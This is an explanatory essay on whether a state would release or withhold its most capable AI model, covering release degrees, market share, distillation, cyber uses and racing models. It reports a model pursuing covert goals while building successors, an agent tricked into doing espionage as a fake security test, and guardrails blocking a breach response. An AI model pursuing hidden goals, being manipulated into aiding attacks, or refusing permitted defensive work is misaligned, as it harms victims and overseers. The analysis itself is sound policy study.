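# Would a State Release or Withhold Its Most Capable AI Model? Market Dominance and the Risk of Losing Control

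## The question and what its leading form assumes

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies train general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and decide who may use them. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. They can write software, find security holes in other people's software and speed up research, so governments care who gets them. Would a state with the most capable model in the world let others use it or withhold it?

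People often phrase this question in a way that reveals the answer they expect. One invented example is "Surely a government with a better model would release it to corner the market?" Another, which leans the other way, is "Surely no government would release something it cannot control?" Both are leading questions, meaning that their wording suggests an answer or takes a disputed claim for granted, and such wording can change the answers people give. Each raises a real consideration, since a superior product does win customers and distributing a machine that ignores its operators is a bad idea. But these considerations favor opposite choices, and explaining where each question goes wrong requires defining a few terms.

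### Weights and degrees of release

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine what output it gives for an input. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. But the finished weights are just a file, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, change it and pass it on. Degrees of release differ mainly in who holds the file and who can only send requests to the model.

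*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Four degrees of release cover most of the differences that matter to a state's choice.

| Degree | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The organisation that built it | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Trusted-partner access | Organisations that the developer or a government has approved | Each partner's access, but not the results partners already have |
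| Hosted access | Customers, through an app or a programming interface (API) | Access and features, but not the answers customers have saved |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | In practice, nothing |

A company that keeps a model at the first of these degrees may still use it heavily. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it by whether the model does privileged tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can use the same model. This second definition recognises that a model can be powerful inside a company without being a product, which the word "withheld" obscures. *Internal Deployment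 Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that an outside customer's chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers, whereas an internal research system might be able to.

With trusted-partner and hosted access, the weights stay on servers that the developer controls. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer enforce rules of use, monitor customers and revoke their access. However, Solaiman notes that developers cannot fully tell whether approved users are sharing passwords or screens. Cutting off a customer also does not retrieve the answers that the customer has already collected. A rival may have used those answers for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its ability at lower cost.

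A developer cannot reliably withdraw a model once its weights are public. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take it down, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but a determined person can find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later, but nobody can undo an open release. All else being equal, a developer who is unsure should therefore start with less access and extend it, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.

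Sometimes a model moves along the scale against its owner's wishes. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later. Weights could also be stolen. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### What the market question takes for granted

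The question about cornering the market assumes that a government would release its own model. In the United States and China, however, companies own most frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI in China. Governments can still pressure these companies. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Stix and colleagues also mention that firms might one day merge with government projects or undergo a soft form of nationalisation. For now, the realistic question is whether a government would permit, restrict or encourage a company's release. The company has its own reasons to release a model, starting with the need for revenue.

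A developer can also release a model partially or selectively, although the verb "release" suggests a single act that a government either performs or doesn't. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, and companies' practice since then supports this. OpenAI gave vetted security specialists a version of its GPT-5.5 model with fewer guardrails than the ordinary one. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that such selective access lets a developer limit dangerous uses and still earn money. A developer can also keep a model and sell a weaker version of it. One of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies to routinely train a large model, never release it,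 and distil it into cheaper ones for customers. So even a sound commercial argument for release shows only that some model would go to some users, not that the best model would go to everyone.

Whether anyone can corner the market is an empirical question. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run. In economic theory, high training costs and low running costs can let the leader capture a large market quickly while competitors struggle to pay for training. But leads may be short. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. A customer who can wait some months for a free near-equivalent has less reason to pay a monopolist's price.

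Publishing a model's weights, the widest kind of release, also partly conflicts with the goal of market dominance, which means a share of world use large enough to set prices, standards or terms of access. Publishing may be the fastest way to spread a model, and it may give the publisher influence over standards. But the publisher then cannot charge for each use or cut anyone off, so it gives up most of its control over prices and terms.

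A state may value other aims above market share. *Geopolitical Considerations*, by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, describes several. Widely used American open models could help the United States set global norms for AI and deepen its alliances. But hostile states could also use these models in military and intelligence work, and the models could spare those states some of the investment in chips that US export controls aim to make difficult. A government weighing these effects might accept a smaller market share to deny a rival the technology, or give a model away at a loss to keep allies from adopting someone else's.

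The remaining assumption, that an unreleased model does not exist, is false. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that its staff made heavy use of an internal "Model 2", which it had no plans to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* quotes the company's judgement that Model 2 was "overall slightly more capable" than Mythos 5. By November the gap between unreleased and public models had apparently grown. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. By then, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for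 more than 150 years. There may be other models that outsiders don't know about, since at the closed end of Solaiman's scale only a select group within the developer knows that the system exists.

Asking whether a government would release a model it could not control assumes that the government would know whether it could control the model. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in capability. The question also assumes that control is lost at release, and whether that is true depends on the danger being considered.

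### Misuse, copying and loss of control

People who explain why a developer would withhold a model tend to treat three different reasons as one. The reasons need to be separated because withholding works much better against some dangers than others.

Misuse is harm that people do with a model that works as they ask. Anthropic gave this reason in April 2026, when it declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) presented the model as the company's most capable to date, and it was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that about 50 companies and organisations got access instead, so that they could patch those flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Anthropic set them a price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model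 and $125 per million returned, and also provided a pool of free credits. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, an update on the partner programme, explains that general release would require safeguards that no developer, to the company's knowledge, had yet built. Withholding a model for this reason is naturally temporary, because it can end when the safeguards are good enough or the flaws have been fixed.

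A developer worried about copying fears that rivals will learn from the model or use it to speed up their own work, even if the model is not dangerous. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, preserving a competitive advantage came up in 12 of 25 transcripts as a reason to keep research-capable models internal, and fears about capabilities spreading came up in six. Ten transcripts contained a reason outside the three headings, namely that computing power is scarce and a company may do better by using it for its own research than for serving customers. Better safeguards against misuse would not change the concern about copying or the choice of how to use scarce computing power. For a state, copying matters most when the rival is another state. The degree of release makes a large difference here, because hosted access exposes only the model's outputs, while open weights give rivals the whole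 model.

Loss of control means that a system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it in ways they cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues define it more strictly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Neither definition requires an ill-intentioned user, so keeping users away doesn't remove the danger. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." One of the two main threat scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe takes place inside the developer, where a model with covert goals could help build its successors, perhaps with fewer safeguards than a public product would have.

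Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks that open weights make worse, because they found no substantial evidence that it belongs there. That conclusion calls for some caution, because Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open weights and has an interest in it, and because a lack of evidence about models to date is weak evidence about stronger ones. There is also at least one way release could increase the risk, since nobody can correct or shut down every copy of a model that thousands of people have downloaded, as the host of a closed model can. Still, the case for withholding is clearest for misuse and copying. A government that keeps a model from the public but runs it throughout its own ministries may do very little to reduce the risk of losing control.

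Outsiders usually cannot tell why a developer has withheld a model, because the same decision could have several reasons. Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, TheZvi thought the model might be specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to accelerate others.

### "They have not released it, so they do not have it"

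The assumption that unreleased models do not exist often appears as an inference: a government has released no superior model, so it has none. There is something to this. If a state would probably release such a model, the absence of a release is evidence against the model's existence. How strong the evidence is depends on how probable release would have been, and Bayes' rule gives the amount:

P(model | no release) = P(no release | model) × P(model) ÷ [P(no release | model) × P(model) + P(no release | no model) × P(no model)]

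Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a superior model exists. A state without one cannot release it, so P(no release | no model) is 1. Out of 1,000 such situations, 200 would have a model and 800 would not.

If states release superior models 90% of the time, 20 of the 200 stay hidden. An observer who sees no release is then in one of 820 situations, and a model exists in 20 of them, or about 2.4%, so the inference is nearly sound. If states release such models only 30% of the time, 140 stay hidden, and the figure is 140 out of 940, or about 15%. The observer started at 20%, so they have learned rather little. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the release rate for states.

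Delays in release weaken the inference further. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and Stix and colleagues report that the company finished a voice-cloning system in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Suppose that states eventually release 90% of their superior models, but that at any moment half of those are still unreleased. Then only 90 of the 200 are public and 110 are hidden, so the chance that a model exists is about 12%, compared with 2.4% if we ignore the delay.

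The prior matters at least as much. If it is 80%, the absence of a release lowers the probability to about 29% when the release rate is 90%, and to about 74% when the release rate is 30%. Given what Mills reports, even a prior of 80% now looks too low for the leading American companies. There is much less evidence for setting a prior on a secret government model.

The best available hint about a reasonable release rate concerns companies rather than states. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on factors such as the company or government intervention. That is closer to the 30% case than the 90% case. The evidence is thin because only 25 of 182 invited researchers took part, and the interviews date from August and September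 2025. Dissenters also had a good argument based on financial pressure to release, which ten transcripts mention. One startup founder remarked that holding a model back is expensive for firms that must keep raising money. A state that funds a model through taxes is under less of that pressure, which would lower its release rate.

An observer can also look for signs other than a release. Some of the researchers expected insiders to leak milestones or companies to boast of them, and an unexplained mathematical proof would be a fairly conspicuous sign. If a state's programme produced no leaks and no surprising results over several years, that would be stronger evidence than the lack of a product. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, discussing a proposed US federal law, warns that purely internal systems may give regulators no signal at all. A government can also keep secrets better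 than a company can.

### A neutral form of the question

Without the assumptions, the question becomes: which state, choosing which degree of release, for what gain, and at what added risk?

Added risk here is what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. They caution that small increases can accumulate into a large one. If a government already uses a model internally, that use carries a risk of loss of control whether or not customers get access. The added risk of hosted access is then mostly what outside users might do with the model and what rivals might learn from it, plus any increase in the chance of losing control that comes from wider use. The gain should be counted the same way. If hosted access would bring in most of the customers, the case for open weights has to rest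 on the customers and allies that only open weights would win.

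## What a state gains by releasing its best model and by keeping it

The commercial case for release begins with the advantage of having the most customers. A model costs a lot to train but little to run, so a developer with more customers can spread the training cost more widely. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) gives a training cost of roughly $200 million for a frontier open-weight model. At $200 million, a developer with one million customers must recover $200 from each, while a developer with 100 million must recover $2. The larger developer can undercut the smaller one and still make a profit, and its lower prices bring in more customers to share the cost.

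Those customers may then find it hard to leave. Software companies that build on the leading model write their instructions and tests around how it behaves, and their engineers learn its tools. Economists call the expense of redoing this work a switching cost. If most developers build on one model, its formats can become the standard that other suppliers copy. The country behind the model can also profit from selling what people need to run it, such as chips and cloud computing (rented servers), even if the model itself is free.

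In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argued that a state at the hub of a global network can cut others off from it or monitor what passes through it. A hosted model gives the supplier's government the same political power, at least in principle, over a foreign ministry or bank that relies on it.

In the strongest version of this argument, a technical lead of a year or two would be enough if switching became so hard for customers in that time that they stayed after rivals caught up. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether customers become locked in before rivals catch up.

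### How long a cost advantage lasts

High training costs protect a leader only from rivals that must pay them too, and latecomers pay much less. According to research that Woodward and Rogoyski cite, better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that matches the leader's model two years later therefore needs about an eighth of the computing, even without better chips. Meanwhile, the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold per year since 2020. The leader must spend more each year to stay ahead of followers who can match its older models for less and less. By contrast, the first company to build a railway could profit from the same track for decades.

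Publishing the weights weakens the leader's position further. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) explains why, though it mainly considers the prompt publication of code, algorithms and ideas. In the short run, publication spreads existing techniques, because software is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everybody else. Over a period long enough for new research, publication can also reduce investment, because a firm that cannot keep its ideas to itself earns less from them and so may spend less on finding new ones. For this reason, economists in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter see temporary monopoly profits as a spur to innovation.

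Firms still have some incentives to do research when they share their discoveries. Doing original research helps a firm stay able to understand and use other people's discoveries. Copying takes time, which gives the originator a head start. A firm may also own a complementary asset, meaning something that gains value from the idea the firm gives away. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a technique for reaching its own difficult ore and profits even if competitors copy the technique. After weighing these effects, Bostrom could not say whether a general rule of openness would speed up progress or slow it down.

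Bostrom asked what would be good for the world, and a state would weigh the effects differently. Bostrom counts cheaper AI for everyone as a benefit, but a government that wants to stay ahead may count its rivals' share of that benefit as a loss. However, a government can replace lost monopoly profits with public money, so it can afford to give a model away for longer than most private firms could. Much also depends on complementary assets, since a country that sells chips and cloud services has more to gain from a free model than a country that only trains models.

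### What the market figures count

Chinese companies have gone furthest in giving away strong models, so their results are the best available evidence of what releasing models for free achieves. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that people downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face more than 2 billion times in 2025, 41% of the site's total. American models had about 1.6 billion downloads, or 31%.

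Download counts don't show how many people use a model, though, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company may fetch it once and serve a million people. Published counts also differ. The newsletter Technically reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a cumulative billion downloads by March 2026, whereas Rhodium Group credits them with more than 1.4 billion in 2025 alone. Download counts also leave out the leading closed models, which nobody can download.

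Token counts come closer to measuring actual use. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, publishes how many tokens each model processes. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of this traffic in late 2024, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), which counts only the nine largest vendors, found that Chinese labs' share rose from 15% to 52% in the year to mid-April 2026. Asplund's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* also put Chinese open models above 50% in the summer, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report about 61% of usage among the top models. The exact share depends on which models an analyst includes, but it has risen quickly.

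However, OpenRouter may carry only 1–2% of the world's tokens. That estimate is rough because it comes from TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a summary of a broadcast. OpenRouter's customers also lean toward open models, since a company that has settled on one closed supplier has little reason to use an intermediary. Kotasthane and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe shares on OpenRouter as global usage. OpenRouter's data could also understate open models' share, because it excludes models that companies run on their own servers, which they can do only if they have the weights.

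Token share is also a poor guide to revenue. CodeSOTA notes that premium vendors charge 10 to 30 times as much per token. If Chinese models process 52% of tokens and every other token costs ten times as much, the Chinese share of spending is about 10%. If the others cost 30 times as much, it is about 3.5%. The real share is probably higher, since plenty of American models are cheap, but a supplier could have most of the traffic and little of the revenue. Asplund estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue per token fell by about 60% as Chinese models took over its traffic.

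Prices help explain the traffic. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, compared two models with equal scores on a popular index of ability. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. If customers had regarded the two as interchangeable, hardly anyone would have paid for GPT-5.2. But the investor Tunguz (2025) examined usage data at the end of 2025 and found that even drastic price differences affected demand only weakly. A plausible reason, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, is that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, and many people will pay for those.

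Companies increasingly send routine requests to cheap models and difficult ones to expensive models, which Rhodium Group says can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90%. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase nearly halved its internal AI spending while its developers' token use grew, partly by making cheap Chinese models the default for its engineers. *Growing price pressure in the AI market*, which summarises a Financial Times report, describes the same practice taking traffic from Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos with heavier guardrails. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to win a growing share of repetitive work. One state's models could therefore dominate world use by volume while another state's companies earned most of the profit, and a government that wants "dominance" could mean either.

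How long the profit from the expensive models lasts depends on how long customers must wait for a free substitute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on extended simulated attacks than on narrow tasks.

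The tests may overstate how close open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private figure is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work. All of these estimates also compare open models only with closed models that outsiders can test. The gap would be larger against the unreleased models that Mills described, but customers cannot buy those.

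The lag between open and closed models has shortened over the longer term. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimates that open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in early 2023, until July 2024. They matched GPT-4o, released in May 2024, by December of that year. If the lag stays well under a year, the market argument holds only if customers become dependent very quickly.

### Why wide use of a published file is not dominance

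A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over price and access, no matter how many people use the model. Another company can host the same model for less if the developer charges too much for hosted access, and a customer that quarrels with the developer can keep running its copy. In Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, the telecoms firm Orange compared running a Chinese model on European servers to buying a painting in China and bringing it home.

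A licence can restore a little of this control. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) points out that Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K3 model requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. But the clause binds only companies that a court can reach and that care about being sued, so a foreign intelligence service, for instance, could ignore it.

In 2024, before Moonshot began publishing its Kimi models, its founder Yang Zhilin said in an interview quoted by Kotasthane and colleagues that if he had a leading model, "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational", and that laggards were the ones who might do it. A laggard has little monopoly profit to lose, and it can reduce what the leader can charge by giving away a model that is nearly as good. An opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues instead that the United States should stay open to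 extend its lead, because earlier openness attracted talent and prepared the way for later innovation. That may be right about research and hosted products, but it does not address Yang's point about the revenue from a leader's best weights.

Defenders of the market argument can reply that users of a released model come to depend on what they need to run it. Sharma, a law professor, points to servers, chips and trained engineers. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and it has pledged to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa. DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day it came out. Alibaba gives away Qwen and sells the cloud service on which many developers run it. Kotasthane and colleagues report that Alibaba's cloud revenue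 grew 34% in a year and attribute much of that to Qwen, although demand for cloud computing would have grown anyway.

Users also need new models from the supplier. A country that builds its public services on a Chinese model can keep the weights forever, but within a year or so its system will be dated unless the supplier publishes a new one. Sharma considers this the deepest source of dependence. It gives the supplier's government bargaining power, because that government can block the release of new models even though it cannot recall old ones.

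Sharma calls this dependence shallow today, because engineers can still move a Chinese model to American chips in days, and a ministry can switch to an American model within months. Rhodium Group also thinks lock-in is hard to achieve with models, since many companies already use several at once.

Leading open models have lost much of their share within a few years. Meta's Llama was the base for about 40% of new derivative models (models that developers make by adapting an existing one) in late 2023, according to figures that Technically cites. By March 2026 it had about 10%, and Qwen had become the favourite. Tunguz found that DeepSeek's share among open models fell from nearly 80% to 40% within 2025. Llama's decline is good evidence that weights alone do not keep customers, since developers evidently left without much trouble. It is weaker evidence about the full Chinese package, because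 Meta never combined Llama with a national programme of chips, loans and training.

Releasing a model can also influence technical standards. Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising two techniques that are now normal in frontier models, including one that runs only the most relevant parts of a large model for each request. This influenced how AI is built around the world and brought DeepSeek prestige, but it cannot collect a fee from the American companies that use the same methods.

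### How release helps rivals catch up

A rival can distil a model through hosted access alone. It opens accounts, sends many questions that require the skill it wants, such as repairing software, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It thereby skips much of the expensive trial and error behind the original answers. The rival does not get an exact copy, and it still needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it.

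American companies have accused Chinese ones of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI accused DeepSeek in early 2025. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes Chinese labs creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around access limits and systematically collect answers. In the summer of 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation after its Kimi K3 came close to Fable 5 on important coding tests.

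Kotasthane and colleagues mention two possible signs of copying. Kimi K3 has sometimes identified itself as Claude, but this is weak evidence because the public web contains many of Claude's answers and a model could pick up the name there. The earlier Kimi K2 resembled one Claude model in how it carried out tasks more closely than some Claude models resemble each other. That is harder to explain as an accident, but it does not show how much of Kimi's ability came from copying.

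People in China disagree about how much the country's labs rely on distillation. Anthropic cites an article in a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which the labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who said labs use it as a shortcut. Anthropic is one of the accusers and wants tighter US controls, so it had a reason to choose these examples. Others in China credit the labs' own work. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares the country's developers to a study group whose members learn from each other's published models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, argued in 2024 that closed source gives only temporary protection and had not stopped others from catching up with OpenAI.

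Both accounts could be partly true, and the size of the lag cannot show how much each explains. A follower that reaches a model's level some months after release may have copied its answers or may have made the same discoveries a little later. Rhodium Group concludes that it will remain hard to tell how much Chinese progress depends on American inputs as long as nobody can see who is distilling or where Chinese labs get their computing power.

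Even a modest effect from distillation could matter to a state. If it shortened a lead from ten months to six, the leader would lose four months of premium prices and of any military advantage. Limiting access to trusted partners lowers the risk, since a few dozen known organisations are easier to watch than millions of accounts. Fear of copying may already have influenced policy. Tech Policy Press mentions a single-source report that the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 partly because a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

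### What exclusive use is worth

A state that keeps its best model can use it while rivals have nothing as capable. AI research may be the most valuable use, because it can improve the next model. Anthropic argues that as frontier models do more of this research, they will help build their successors and an advantage in computing will compound. Rhodium Group says leading labs are beginning to speed up development with their own models.

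The gain from exclusive use depends on how much of the research the model takes over. Suppose it does a quarter of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. Research then goes a third faster, so the developer does 16 months' work in a year, a gain of only four months. If the model does nine-tenths of the work, research could go ten times as fast, unless experiments have to wait for chips.

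A developer can use its model for research whether or not it sells access, so the advantage of keeping the model is that rivals can't use it for their own research. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have both distilled American models and used them as research tools. A state that expects AI to do most research soon would therefore lose more by selling access than current revenue figures suggest.

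Cyber operations give a state a more immediate reason to keep a model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 British and American government testers compared Kimi K3 with closed models on 41 recent flaws in a web browser component. The best closed models averaged twenty successes at running any code they chose, the most serious result of an attack, while Kimi K3 had none. So a lag that looks small on a general index can leave a state without a weapon that the best models would provide. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which makes the comparison unrepresentative for ordinary customers but about right for a government, which could run its own model without safeguards.

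Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security company 360, calls the result "one-way transparency" because the United States can see China's vulnerabilities but not the other way around. Anthropic describes the reverse case, writing that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model as capable as Mythos, China's government would have had first access to the model's ability to find and combine software flaws.

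The advantage is temporary, and a government cannot use it fully for attack and defence at the same time. Defenders benefit when software maintainers get the model, as some did through Anthropic's partner programme. With Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Those fixes also protect adversaries who use Firefox, and they show everyone where the flaws were. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. If a government keeps flaws secret to exploit them, its own citizens stay exposed until someone else finds the flaws.

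Releasing a model can help both sides in intelligence work, which complicates the case for secrecy. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The group had tricked the model into treating the operation as a security test, and the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Hosted access gave a rival's spies the use of an American capability, but it also let Anthropic see what they were doing. The group would have had to find another model if Anthropic had kept this one to itself, and no supplier would have been watching if the group had run a downloaded model on its own servers.

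A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. Bostrom imagines that making an advanced system controllable takes six months of extra work after the rest of the system is ready. A developer with a long lead can do that work and remain first, but one with a rival close behind may have to skip it or give up the lead. Bostrom expects openness to make races closer, because developers would have the same algorithms and differ only in computing power and data. A longer lead improves safety only if the developer uses the time for this work, and secrecy doesn't ensure that it will.

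### What withholding costs a supplier

A state gains leverage over the foreign customers it supplies, but that leverage can also drive them away. In June 2026 a US export order led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for every user. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, even from allies. Other countries have few choices, because the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI.

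Al Carns, a member of the British parliament, quickly complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Fortune, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step toward making such cut-offs normal. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders, and a Japanese lab promised frontier ability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser regard these announcements as deliberate replies. The order may well have influenced the timing and the sales pitch, but developers need far longer than a day to train a model.

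There is much less evidence that customers changed supplier. The Center for European Policy Analysis wrote that European and Asian customers were now looking to less erratic sources. But executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French software company ChapsVision told Reuters soon after the order that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes a researcher at France's national research centre who finds that most European businesses still put performance and productivity ahead of sovereignty. These firms seem more interested in having a backup supplier than in replacing the ones they use.

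Low prices are a better explanation for most of the rise in OpenRouter's figures than customers leaving because of the order. Chinese labs already had more than half of the tokens that CodeSOTA counted in April, two months before the order. Anthropic also restored foreign access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after less than three weeks, and few large organisations can replace a supplier in that time. The longer-term effects may take years to appear in contracts.

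One documented switch had a different cause. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face asked closed models for help responding to the attack, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests. It then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the breach, Rhodium Group reports. A customer can therefore lose a capability because of a model's built-in restrictions as well as a government order, and the open-weight model gave Hugging Face a way around both.

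Governments have been divided over how to respond. Austria urged the European Union to explore hosting Anthropic, which would have brought the American supplier closer (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* also disagreed. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not match systems like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investments and credible trade threats.

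The high cost of independence supports Röttger's view in the short run. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country can run open-weight or licensed models on its own infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, while training a frontier model costs billions and is getting more expensive. About 70% of the national AI projects that one index tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A country with its own servers and a downloaded model has a fallback, but a less capable one than the best closed model.

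So a cut-off probably hurts the supplier more by weakening its future bargaining power than by reducing immediate sales, as customers divide their work among suppliers and pay for backups. The damage also depends on what the supplier had promised. Revoking access after selling it harms people who relied on the model, such as a hospital that built a service on it, and gives them reason to doubt the state's other products. A state that never sells its best model avoids this harm but gives up revenue and influence.

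## Game-theory models of racing, releasing and holding back

A state's gain from releasing a model depends partly on what other states do. For example, a state gains little by keeping a model secret if a rival is about to publish one just as good. Game theory is the mathematical study of such interdependent choices. In a game, each player, here a state or an AI developer, chooses a strategy. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, if no player could get a higher payoff by changing only its own strategy.

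An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states each choose between developing AI cautiously and developing it fast. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, which makes going fast a dominant strategy. So both go fast, even though both would prefer that they both be cautious.

Most of the game-theory models below deal with building AI and leave out what happens to it afterwards. They are still relevant because releasing an AI model changes how close rivals are and what they know about each other.

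### How rivalry erodes precautions

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

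When a team knows nobody's capability, including its own, lowering its safety level slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting another team win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when s = μ ÷ (e × n). If that number is above 1, the team chooses full safety. More rivals and more enmity therefore make the outcome more dangerous, while a higher μ makes it safer because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

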